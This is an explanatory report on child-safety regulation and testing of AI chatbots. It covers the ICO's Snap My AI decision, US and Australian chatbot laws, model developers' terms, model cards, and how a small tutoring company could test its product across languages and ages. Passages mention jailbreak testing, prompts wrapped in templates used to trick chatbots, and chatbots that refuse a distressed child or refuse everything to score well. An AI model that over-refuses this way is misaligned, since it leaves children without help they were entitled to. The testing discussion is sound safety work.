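Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, began to consider a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February and for all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how the chatbot worked. Snap sent each message to OpenAI's model with some of the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether their stated age was between 13 and 17, their city if they had shared their location, and Snap's rules for how the chatbot should respond. Snap checked the model's reply against a list of terms before displaying it. If a message was about certain subjects, Snap showed the user vetted information and self-help resources instead of the model's reply.

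Teenagers were a large part of My AI's audience. During the weeks when only subscribers had access, about 35.5% of daily users were 13 to 17. After the full launch, that age group made up about 13% of monthly UK users.

Snap wrote a DPIA three days before the first launch and revised it three times by the end of May. In all four versions, Snap stated that teenagers faced "compounded" risks and that the risk to them remained high even with its safeguards. It listed no safeguards specifically for teenagers in the two versions that preceded the launches. The ICO thought the assessments were cursory, with one-word ratings and no reasons given.

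The ICO met Snap on 20 April, the day after the full launch, and later asked informally for its DPIA. Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and that it preferred to answer the ICO's published questions about generative AI instead. The ICO then used its formal powers, and Snap handed over complete copies of all four versions on 5 June.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its chatbot, My AI. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly described what it did with people's data, justified using generative AI, or assessed the risks to teenagers. These risks included advertising, the sensitive facts that users might reveal, and teenagers' limited understanding of a new technology. The ICO cited Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's responses as evidence that people were revealing their ethnicity and sexual orientation. It proposed that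 Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had completed a satisfactory assessment, which would in effect have switched the chatbot off in the UK.

Snap sent a fifth DPIA on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. IAPP's article for privacy professionals, *Snap My AI ICO decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, calls the hearing somewhat unusual. The new DPIA identified seven main risks, including that My AI might give biased, harmful or misleading answers and that teenagers might rely on it too heavily for emotional support and become isolated. For each risk, Snap estimated likelihood and severity, explained its safeguards, rated the remaining risk and discussed alternatives it had rejected. It also assessed the risks to teenagers separately under each of the code's 15 standards.

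Snap now listed safeguards for teenagers too. It placed each user in an age group, based on the lower of their declared age and the age it inferred from their behaviour, and instructed the model to answer in a way appropriate to that group. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and were later able to switch it off. Snap also tried to make the chatbot less useful for cheating on homework, partly by having it refuse to write essays.

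Snap had recorded the risk as "high". A company that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the ICO before going ahead, and Snap had not. Snap said its staff had concluded in February that the risk was medium, but entered it wrongly and then copied the mistake into three more versions. A senior executive signed a statement confirming this account. The ICO noted the contrast between an error repeated four times and a process Snap called rigorous, but accepted the explanation.

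On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that Snap's fifth DPIA met the legal requirements and that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It named Snap Inc. as the sole controller and treated OpenAI as a processor. The dispute over who was a controller had concerned Snap's UK subsidiary, and nobody seems to have argued that OpenAI should share responsibility.

The clearest lesson for later deployers is to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market, as the ICO told companies in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), published on the same day. Snap's users had been talking to My AI for almost nine months before the company produced an assessment that satisfied the ICO. The decision made no final finding on whether the earlier versions had been lawful.

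The decision offers less guidance on testing. The ICO assessed Snap's document rather than the chatbot. The published text, which the ICO partly redacted, describes the age-group instruction as a safeguard but reports no test of whether the model followed it. The ICO declined to endorse some of Snap's reasoning, such as its prediction that people would be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine, but accepted that it was enough for Snap to have considered the question and written down its answer.

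A company could still fall short by relying on guesses. The decision quotes an earlier High Court judgment that a DPIA requires "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", and that a demonstrably false basis is a failure. If the ten-person company wrote that its system prompt prevented harmful replies, and ten minutes of testing would have shown that it didn't, the company might fail that standard.

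### The study helper at home and at school

The Children's Code clearly applies to the study helper when UK families subscribe at home. The company must complete a DPIA before it sells the product, and must consider younger and older pupils separately in it. A sensible DPIA would give reasons for each risk rating, as Snap's fifth version did, and state what the developer may do with the messages.

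The code may not apply when a school buys the helper. The ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)* explains that the code does not apply if the company handles pupils' data only on the school's instructions and only for the school's educational purposes. The school would then be the controller and would be responsible for any DPIA, with help from the company. A child who uses the helper at home may therefore be protected by an assessment from the people who built it, but in class the same child depends on an assessment by people who have never seen the system prompt.

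The company could easily become a controller in schools too, by deciding for itself which data to collect and how to use it, or by using pupils' conversations to improve the product. Calling the company a processor in the contract cannot prevent this, because the ICO looks at what the company actually does. This makes re-evaluation harder, because a company that tests its product on pupils' real conversations may take on a controller's duties, and it needs a lawful basis for using those conversations. That seems fair, since the company would then have to do the assessment that it is best placed to do.

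The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) reports on audits of 28 education technology companies whose products UK schools use widely. According to the news site DIGIT, almost 70% had unknowingly become controllers for at least some uses of children's data, often by using pupils' data to monitor performance or to develop and test features. The 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children's data in education technology* adds that nearly 80% could not show how they had built data protection into their products or meaningfully considered children's needs. Several AI features lacked adequate safeguards, particularly where they used another company's AI. The ICO plans a separate code for education technology, which could settle who must assess what.

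The ICO has also begun to fine companies that have no assessment. In February 2026 it fined the discussion site Reddit £14.47 million. The ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) explains that Reddit allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to join but had not assessed the risks to children before January 2025, and had no effective check to keep out under-13s. Reddit has appealed. The ICO fined MediaLab, the owner of the image site Imgur, £247,590 for similar failures. Neither case concerned a chatbot, but a small company with no written assessment is in a much worse position than Snap was.

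### California's assessment and the First Amendment

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, borrowed heavily from the UK code. The act applies to businesses whose online services children are likely to access. Before offering a new service, a business would have had to assess in writing the risks to children, including whether the design could expose them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce those risks.

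NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, challenged the Act under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. NetChoice argued that the state was making companies give an opinion on a contested question: which lawful material is harmful to children. It also argued that requiring companies to act on that opinion would lead them to remove lawful material to satisfy the state. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2024 that the assessment was probably unconstitutional.

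The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, shared the industry's objection. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, it welcomed the ruling but stressed that privacy rules that do not depend on content are often constitutional. A requirement to assess how long a company stores children's messages might therefore survive, while a requirement to assess whether its chatbot says harmful things would be more likely to be struck down. That would make re-evaluation harder to require, because it is mostly about what the chatbot says.

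A narrower law that required only facts might avoid the problem, because American courts give the state more freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts than opinions. A statement such as "Our chatbot gave a crisis number in 94 of 100 test conversations about suicide" is closer to a fact than "our service poses a moderate risk of harmful content". But the state would still have to choose which replies count as failures, and a company could object that this choice regulates speech.

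A district court blocked the rest of the Act in March 2025, and the Ninth Circuit partly reversed that order on 12 March 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a law firm's analysis, NetChoice had not shown enough to block the definition of which services the Act covers or the rule on estimating users' ages. The court continued to block the restrictions on manipulative design and on using children's data because their wording was probably too vague, and its ruling did not revive the assessment.

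The two sides describe the outcome differently. NetChoice says that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) that the court largely reversed the order. Much of the difference comes from what they count, since the lower court had blocked the whole Act and the appeals court unblocked parts that NetChoice had not separately defeated. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief defending the Act for the children's media group Common Sense Media, takes the supporters' view in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*.

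The case has returned to the district court, and Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the Act may stay unenforceable for some time. Earlier in the litigation, California agreed to delay enforcement while NetChoice pursued its challenge.

Vermont and Nebraska passed their own design codes in 2025. Both put duties on the company that runs the online service, but neither requires it to write an impact assessment. Vermont's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a minimum duty of care towards minors in how a company uses their data and designs its service. Nebraska's focuses more on design features and on tools for children and parents. Both treat minors largely as one group and set no separate standards for different languages. The laws may still face legal challenges because, according to Holland & Knight, some of the terms at issue in California also appear in other states' codes.

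### Laws for companion chatbots

Laws aimed directly at chatbots mostly prescribe specific safeguards for companies to build. The table compares two laws in force in the US, a bill that California's governor vetoed, and Australia's codes. None has separate requirements for different languages.

| Law | Who must comply | Main demand | Treatment of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | Operator of an AI companion | Safeguard: respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and disclose that it is AI | Same rules for everyone |
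| California's SB 243 (2025) | Whoever makes the chatbot platform available to a user in the state | Safeguard and report: keep a self-harm protocol and report each year | Extra safeguards for users known to be minors |
| California's AB 1064 (vetoed in 2025) | Companies offering companion chatbots to children | Safeguard: ensure that the chatbot is not foreseeably capable of specified harms | Under-18s as one group |
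| Australia's codes (in force from 2026) | Provider of the online service | Assessment and safeguard: judge the risk of harmful material and keep children from it | Under-18s as one group |

The definition of "operator" in the California Legislature's *CA SB243* can include a company that has never trained a model. It probably does not cover a developer that only sells model access to another business, because that business makes the platform available to users. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*, a law firm's guide, advises companies that use another company's chatbot to revise their contracts to require the supplier to comply with the law, let them monitor conversations and explain its safety protocols.

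Whether a product is a companion chatbot depends partly on what it can do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the definition includes features such as a humanlike manner and the ability to sustain a relationship across several conversations. New York's definition also refers to remembering users and starting conversations unprompted, so California's is slightly broader. If the ten-person company began selling in California and gave the study helper a cheerful personality, a name and a memory, it could unintentionally create a companion chatbot.

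One exemption in SB 243 covers a video-game character that talks only about the game and *cannot* discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A games company could be confident that its character qualifies only after testing whether it can lead the character off topic.

The operator's core duty is to keep a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. *SB 300 (Padilla)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to tighten the law, describes the protocol as a way to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user to take breaks.

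According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 243, amendments replaced regular third-party audits with self-reporting, and some supporters withdrew as a result. DLA Piper (2025) nevertheless lists the audits among the law's requirements. Operators will report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including on how often they referred users to crisis services. That count omits the most important cases, in which the chatbot missed a suicidal message. If a chatbot recognised such messages in English but missed them in Spanish, its operator would report fewer referrals, and the figure wouldn't show why.

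AB 1064 would have come closer to requiring a test. A company could hardly claim that its chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child without first trying to make it do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because it might have effectively banned children from using chatbots, and promised to build on SB 243 the following year. Like Baroness Kidron's proposed offence in the UK, the bill set a standard that no company could guarantee every reply would meet. A maximum failure rate would have been easier to meet and to check.

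On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a set of bills, 13 by LAist's count (*Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, 2026). They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Shorter sessions could reduce dependence, but they would not protect a child who receives dangerous advice in the first reply.

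Australia's approach is closer to the UK's. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered codes in September 2025 that cover AI companions, and they took effect in March 2026. Providers must consider the risk that a companion will give children sexually explicit material or content that encourages self-harm, and use measures such as age assurance where the risk warrants them. The duty falls on the provider of the service, even if another firm trained the model. A provider could keep children out altogether without learning much about its chatbot, but if it wants to admit 15-year-olds, it has to judge what the chatbot might tell them. That will be hard to do from the model developer's documents alone.

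## What do model developers demand of their business customers, and what do they tell them?

Model developers make their business customers responsible for checking that a model's output suits the product, and some ask for extra safeguards when the users are children. But the main developers' terms do not require testing in the users' languages or set a minimum number of test messages or a maximum failure rate. Developers mostly give customers a description of the model, which does not have to include safety results for the customers' kind of user.

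A developer's usage policy sets out what its customers may build and which safeguards they must add. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a policy tracker. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) date from 23 March. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek let people download model weights under licences that restrict their use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares those restrictions by broad category, and the last two columns of the table follow its comparison.

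| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek (own licence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of main document | November 2026 | November 2026 | March 2026 | 2025 | Undated in the comparison |
| Products for under-18s | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Not allowed | No specific rule listed | No specific rule listed |
| Human review | For high-stakes actions and licensed advice | For high-risk advice and decisions | For automated decisions that harm people's rights | None listed | Restricts some automated uses |
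| Tests in users' languages | Not required | Not required | Not required | None listed | None listed |
| Response to a breach | Warning, suspension or termination | Warning, limits, suspension or termination | Google monitors for breaches | Termination of the licence | Restriction of use |

### Products for children

The ten-person company could not build the study helper on the Gemini API, because Google forbids customers to use the API in any service that is directed towards under-18s or "likely to be accessed" by them. Google's terms do not define the quoted phrase, but the UK's Children's Code uses almost the same one. If the meaning is the same in both, the ban could also cover a general assistant that many teenagers use. Google Cloud services have separate terms, so the ban may not apply to Google models accessed through them.

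OpenAI allows products for children, but its undated *Under 18 API Guidance* requires customers to take reasonable steps to make sure that what they serve to minors is safe and suitable for their age. It suggests explaining AI to the children, filtering content, monitoring conversations with a way to escalate serious cases, and using age assurance where appropriate. OpenAI's usage policy also prohibits specific conduct, such as promoting unhealthy diets or dangerous challenges to minors.

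The guidance also forbids customers to process the personal data of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, unless they have first arranged for OpenAI to retain none of the data. The age of digital consent is 13 in the UK and 16 in Ireland, so the company would need this arrangement for the study helper's 11- and 12-year-olds in the UK and all its pupils in Ireland. The only lasting record of those conversations might be the company's own. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI also forbids customers to let minors use its services without a parent's or guardian's consent. The company would have to arrange for that consent even when a school is the buyer.

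In its undated guidelines for organisations that serve minors, Anthropic justifies putting the work on these customers by saying that they are "best situated" to understand how their users may interact with the product. It lists safeguards much like OpenAI's and may supply a child-safety system prompt, but warns that such measures "are not infallible". It is unclear how binding the list is, because the guidelines say that customers "should" implement the safeguards, while Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says that the company "requires" them.

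When Anthropic first let customers build products for minors, its own consumer terms barred anyone under 18. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* named tutoring and test preparation as uses that could benefit younger people. A 13-year-old who couldn't have an Anthropic account could therefore use Anthropic's model through a homework app, with protections that a much smaller company had designed.

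### Uses that need a human reviewer

OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including education, without human review. It also prohibits tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits automated decisions in high-risk domains without human supervision if they materially harm people's rights. Its examples of these domains include employment, healthcare and housing, but not education.

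Anthropic's rule is the most detailed. Before a customer delivers high-risk advice or acts on a high-risk recommendation, a qualified person must review it and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy update* limited the high-risk rules to outputs that consumers see, but the current policy covers anyone who uses the model to make such a recommendation, including an employer ranking job applicants internally.

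These contracts define high-risk uses differently from the EU AI Act. Anthropic counts grading as high-risk when an exam determines admission, graduation, licensure or certification, and exempts multiple-choice tests. Grading an end-of-term test that only counts towards a grade might not qualify, although the European Commission's draft guidelines would make the grading tool a high-risk system. A teacher's approval would satisfy Anthropic's requirement for review, but under the draft guidelines it would not remove the duty to test.

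A tutor can also enter a high-risk area by accident, such as assessing a mental health condition, which is on Anthropic's list. Suppose a pupil tells the study helper that she cries every night, and it replies that she probably has depression. A qualified person should have reviewed that reply before she saw it, which is impossible in a live chat. The company can comply only by stopping the model from giving such replies, and it would have to test messages like hers to find out whether it had succeeded. A rule that requires only human review can therefore make testing necessary in practice.

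### The nearest thing to a duty to test

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and its *K12 terms* for schools make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs are appropriate for its use case before using or sharing them. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes customers "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for their use case. Nobody at the ten-person company can read every reply before a pupil does. The only realistic way to follow either clause is to test a sample of likely conversations in advance, and a sample without any Urdu would be hard to defend.

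That reading is reasonable, but neither company states it, and a customer could argue that a few trial questions in English were an evaluation. The remedy is also uncertain. Anthropic's list of clauses whose breach lets it suspend a customer omits the one on evaluating outputs. The list does include a clause requiring customers to comply with the terms as a whole, so Anthropic might be able to suspend them anyway. It could also end the contract for a material breach that the customer failed to fix within 30 days.

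Google has moved towards the same position. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed customers to lower the safety settings only if that was necessary and appropriate. The 2026 terms make customers responsible for determining the right safety settings and factuality tools for their use case. This leaves customers to judge whether the default settings are strong enough, which they can hardly do without trying them.

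Google is unusually frank about models that control robots. Its terms require customers to acknowledge that Google has not tested these models with every make of hardware and does not guarantee that the models will be safe with the hardware they use. The same reasoning would apply to languages and age groups, but the terms contain no equivalent statement.

Many of the other clauses repeat the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell customers to comply with child protection and privacy law, including COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy. Such a clause gives the developer contractual grounds to cut off a company that breaks the law, but it adds no testing duty where the law imposes none. In Britain, for example, such a clause would not fill the gap that the Online Safety Act leaves for private chatbots.

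Anthropic provides its services and outputs "as is", does not warrant that they are accurate, and requires customers to warn users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. That warning does little for an 11-year-old who is using the study helper because she doesn't know the answer. A company can display every disclaimer correctly without knowing how its product behaves.

### Permission to test

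Some terms could hinder customers that want to test their products. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, although it allows model evaluation and benchmarking. Its policy does not define safety testing, but the most likely reading is that a company may check its own product with the messages it expects from users, but needs permission for a serious attempt to break the underlying model. Anthropic states more clearly that a customer may not deliberately bypass the model's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking it, without prior authorisation.

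The problem is most awkward when a tester poses as a child to check that the study helper refuses sexual conversation. Both developers prohibit sexual roleplay involving minors, and Anthropic reports some kinds of child exploitation to the authorities. An automated monitor might not distinguish the tester from an offender. The company should first describe the test to the developer and get written permission, and a developer that wants its customers to protect children should make that permission easy to get.

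OpenAI also restricts what a customer may do with the results. A customer could use an OpenAI model to grade a cheaper model's answers in Urdu. But using those grades to train the cheaper model as a replacement for OpenAI's would probably breach the policy, unless the customer's agreement allowed an exception.

### Who answers for a bad reply

Between the two companies, the contract puts most of the responsibility for outputs on the customer. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application. If a pupil's parents sued OpenAI over something the study helper wrote, OpenAI could try to recover the cost from a firm with ten employees. Anthropic's equivalent clause covers claims related to breaches of its usage rules or to what the customer and its users type in. This looks narrower than OpenAI's clause, but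 the second part could cover many claims about outputs, because every chatbot reply responds to something a user typed.

In return, both developers mainly promise to defend customers against certain claims that the service infringes someone else's intellectual property. Neither makes a similar promise for claims about a dangerous answer to a child. Both normally limit their other liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which would be £18,000 if the ten-person company spent £1,500 a month on the model. The limit does not apply to the customer's promise to cover the developer's costs.

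OpenAI gives one warranty that could matter for testing, which is that the service will conform in all material respects to its documentation. If the documentation contained a specific claim about safety in Polish, a customer could hold OpenAI to it. The warranty gives customers little protection on subjects the documentation doesn't cover.

### What EU law makes developers disclose

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires model developers to give companies that build on their models documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which do not include safety results by language or age. According to the European Commission, developers must supply the documentation without being asked and keep it up to date while the model is in use.

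The word "limitations" could help the ten-person company. If a developer knows that its model often gives wrong answers in Urdu, that is a limitation, and omitting it would be hard to reconcile with the article's purpose. But a developer that has never tested the model in Urdu has nothing to report, and the article does not require it to find out. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and document attempts to break their safeguards. Those tests concern large-scale dangers, and the Commission's list of what customers receive does not include the results.

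Developers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which contains a Model Documentation Form. Chae and colleagues describe the form as a kind of model card. It covers the training data and its origins, the model's capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended uses and restrictions. A developer could record a weakness in a particular language under capabilities and limitations, but the absence of such an entry does not show that the model works well in that language.

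A developer does not have to supply the documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, makes no money from it, and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, provided the model poses no systemic risk. A licence that restricts how people use the model may not qualify, so a developer that tries to prevent harmful uses through its licence can owe its customers more documentation than one that permits every use. If the ten-person company downloaded a model under a fully permissive licence, it might get neither safety rules nor the documents that Article 53 would otherwise require the developer to supply.

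The Commission has been able to fine developers over these duties since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, so a small company that chooses an older model because it is cheap may have to wait for the model's documents.

### Five hundred model cards

For a downloaded model, the model card is often the main source of information. Chae and colleagues studied the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. They searched each card for words linked to 12 risk categories from NIST, the American standards agency. They also recorded whether each model had a licence and whether its card or licence referred to a usage policy.

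| What the model had | Number of models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| Safety-specific content | 376 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| A usage policy | 106 |

The safety figure is probably too high. The keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include any word beginning with "capabilit", and those for information security include "capabilities". A card that mentioned a model's capabilities in mathematics could therefore count towards both categories. These were the two most common, at 256 and 288 models. A keyword match also cannot show whether anyone ran a test. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

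Popular models were not better documented. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of the keywords a card contained. Which company developed the model mattered much more. Cards for Meta's and Google's models contained more of the keywords than cards for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ten-person company could not assume that a model with millions of downloads came with useful safety information.

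The cards also often left out where a model had learned its behaviour. Developers often train a model on another model's answers, or have another model judge its replies. The new model may then pick up the other model's patterns of refusal and its weaknesses. If the other model had learned to respond to talk of self-harm mainly in English, a company using the new one with Polish-speaking children would want to know. Few cards disclose these influences in a standard form.

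Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card. The developer would first list the models that influenced the new one and explain how it trained the new model to behave safely. It would then report how the model responded to direct requests for harmful help, reworded requests, fictional framing, pressure over several messages and jailbreaks. For example, it might report that the model refused 95% of direct requests. The card would also record the test set's size and date, and whether people or a language model judged the answers. Scores on standard benchmarks would be optional.

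This would be a clear improvement for the study helper. The card has a section on self-harm, for example, with boxes for whether the model responds supportively to a person in crisis and suggests emergency help. It is still thin on age and language. The child-safety section records whether the developer tested child-safety scenarios, but does not separate an 11-year-old from a 17-year-old. Language appears only in a box about attempts to get round safeguards by translation, and as a possible gap that the developer ticks if it has not systematically tested safety across languages. A tick there would at least be an honest warning, but a row for each tested language and age group would be more useful, although Chae and colleagues worry that nobody will read the card if it is too long.

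They also acknowledge that developers would be reporting on themselves and might select flattering results, so they suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. Until those exist, a completed card is better evidence of what a developer chose to test than of how safe the model is.

Developers of closed models often publish longer reports, usually called system cards, when they release a new model. A customer should check which version the results describe and whether a multilingual score measures safety or only general knowledge. For a children's product, it should also check whether the tests included messages that a child might write. A system card would not cover the study helper's own configuration, even if it gave separate results for Polish, Urdu and 12-year-olds.

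### A test result belongs to one version

The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose includes a statement that its results apply only to one specific release. A customer's own test results also apply only to the release tested. Many developers offer both a fixed version of a model and a name that always leads to the latest version. If the ten-person company uses that name, its model can change overnight. Test results for a fixed version stay valid longer, but the developer will eventually retire that version.

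The company may get little warning. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises to notify customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do. An update that made the model chattier, or more likely to discuss diets with a 12-year-old, might not require notice. After a notice, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. At one minute per reply, reading the answers to 2,700 test messages in the study helper's three languages would take 45 hours, more than most people work in five days, and some of the readers would need to know Polish or Urdu.

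Anthropic can end its contract with a customer for any reason on 30 days' notice. The company behind the study helper would then have a month to move it to another developer's model and repeat all its tests, possibly in the middle of a school term.

OpenAI advises customers to use its most current flagship models, particularly for products aimed at minors, because they have the latest safety protections. This is sensible in general, but a flagship may cost more than a school can afford, and each new one makes the customer's earlier test results out of date. A company that follows the advice should budget for new tests with every switch and keep the old version running until the new one passes.

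Fine-tuning adds to the customer's testing. Google may keep a customer's tuning examples so that the customer can tune again when the supported models change. The same examples can affect another model differently, so the customer would need to test the result as a new model.

Downloaded weights avoid much of this trouble. They do not change unless the company changes them, and no developer can withdraw the copy on the company's own computers. A test result can therefore remain valid for years if the rest of the product stays the same. But nobody else will repair a fault in that copy. If researchers discovered that the model gave dangerous advice in Urdu, the company would have to learn of the problem and fix it itself.

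### How developers enforce their terms

A developer that supplies its model through an API can monitor its customers and cut off their access. Google logs paying customers' messages for a limited time to detect breaches of its prohibited use policy. OpenAI reserves the right to audit customers that serve minors, and Anthropic commits to auditing them periodically. Neither promises to publish the results. OpenAI has cut off one customer, the toy maker FoloToy. For a company with a single product, losing access could be worse than a fine.

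These checks detect abuse better than they detect poor testing. If a customer has a "high violation rate" and lacks the safeguards for minors, Anthropic may demand them. Sexual messages about children would raise that rate, but wrong explanations of fractions in Urdu would not. A company that had tested nothing could therefore go unnoticed for years if its pupils mostly asked about homework.

Until October 2022, OpenAI's customers needed its approval before launching a product, according to the history at the end of its usage policies. In November 2022 it also stopped requiring them to register their applications. It now requires prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models and for national security and law enforcement uses. An ordinary application needs no approval, even if its users are children. Reviewing every application would be slow and expensive, but a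 model developer could review only products for minors and ask to see the customer's test results.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer monitor the product built on them or switch it off. It can still sue over a breach of its licence, but Chae and colleagues doubt that this would often work. Developers released 61.4% of the 500 models under permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen that covers the protection of minors, but it releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Those models' cards do not mention the policy, so a company could download one without learning that the policy exists. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. It is also unsettled whether copyright, on which these licences depend, protects model weights.

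Custom licences such as Llama's have a firmer basis because they include the usage policy. Chae and colleagues propose to extend this approach by rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching a usage policy. They would also require people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, and have the host site remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures could affect the ten-person company when it chooses a model, but they would do little once the weights were on its own server. Only the company, its pupils and any regulator with the power to ask could then find out that it had not tested in Urdu.

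## How can a company test a model for its own users?

A company can test a model for its own users by sending the finished product messages like those its users are likely to write, and having people who know those users judge the answers. For the study helper, a thorough first round needs about 9,000 answers in English, Polish and Urdu. Software can do much of the grading, but it tends to be least reliable in languages where a small company may also struggle to find human readers.

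Singapore's government has published detailed advice on this kind of testing. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the government's technology agency, GovTech, tested two chatbots before releasing them to the public. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which drew on tests by more than 30 companies. Both cover whole products rather than models alone. Neither gives a full procedure for children who write in three languages, so the ten-person company would have to adapt them.

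### Users, harms and pass marks

The company should start by writing down who its users are and how they use the product. The study helper's pupils, for example, use it in class and alone at home. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) interviewed two teachers who had tried chatbots in science lessons. One had noticed far more inappropriate questions when pupils worked alone than when they worked in groups, where classmates could alert the teacher. If the company only watched lessons, it would learn little about what pupils type at home.

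Next, the company lists the harms that matter for its product. Goh and colleagues suggest starting from published lists of AI risks and keeping only the relevant risks. For example, a maker of aircraft parts may care more about wrong technical answers than about hateful language, while the maker of a companion chatbot may care more about hateful language. Goh and colleagues also advise splitting a category only if its parts need different remedies. IMDA rates harms as more severe when they affect minors or involve suicide, abuse or emergencies.

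For the study helper, a reasonable list, with the most severe harms first, is:

- encouraging self-harm or extreme dieting
- sexual replies
- instructions for dangerous acts, including taking drugs
- encouraging a pupil to depend on the helper for company
- wrong explanations of schoolwork

The company needs separate results for pupils aged 11 and 12 and for those aged 13 to 15. Three languages, two age bands and five harms make 30 groups.

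IMDA wants companies to set their pass marks before testing, as the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For the most serious subjects, such as self-harm, it recommends a "hard gate" that allows no failures on the test set. For other subjects, a company can compare its product with a human doing the same job, a similar product or the product's previous version. GovTech's testing service, Litmus, has a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. A product could give 80 unsafe answers to its 1,600 prompts and still pass, so hard gates are also needed. The ten-person company might reasonably accept a few wrong explanations of fractions, since human tutors make mistakes too, but no replies that encourage self-harm.

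### Writing what pupils would write

Translating an English test set is cheap, but the translated prompts still describe English situations in English ways. GovTech wrote some of its prompts in Singlish, a colloquial English that borrows from Malay, Chinese dialects and Tamil, and included local slang. A pupil in Bradford might type Urdu in Latin letters, switch to English halfway through a sentence, or ask about a family matter that an English-speaking tester would not think of. The company therefore needs native speakers who know children of this age, such as bilingual teachers, to write the prompts from scratch. If they all work from the same list of situations, the company can still compare the model's results across languages.

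Each prompt should target one harm, so that a failure is easy to interpret. The set should include questions, requests and plain statements, ranging from direct to disguised. GovTech wrote 1,600 basic prompts, then put them into templates that people use to trick chatbots, producing 33,600 harder prompts.

Real messages are the best guide to what children ask. Khoo and colleagues, who also worked at GovTech, read 282 prompts from one science lesson and drew on another 26,525 from a teaching chatbot that several teachers had used. Some pupils asked for sexual material or asked how to make a crime legal. Others asked innocent questions about kissing, and one wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" The team used such messages to write 299 test prompts by hand.

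A chatbot that refused to answer the child who felt like a mistake would pass many safety tests, but the refusal could hurt the child. For each prompt, the company should write down what a good answer would do, such as reassure the child and suggest talking to a trusted adult. It also needs harmless prompts that look risky, such as biology homework about reproduction. Otherwise, the helper could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

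### Keeping children out of danger

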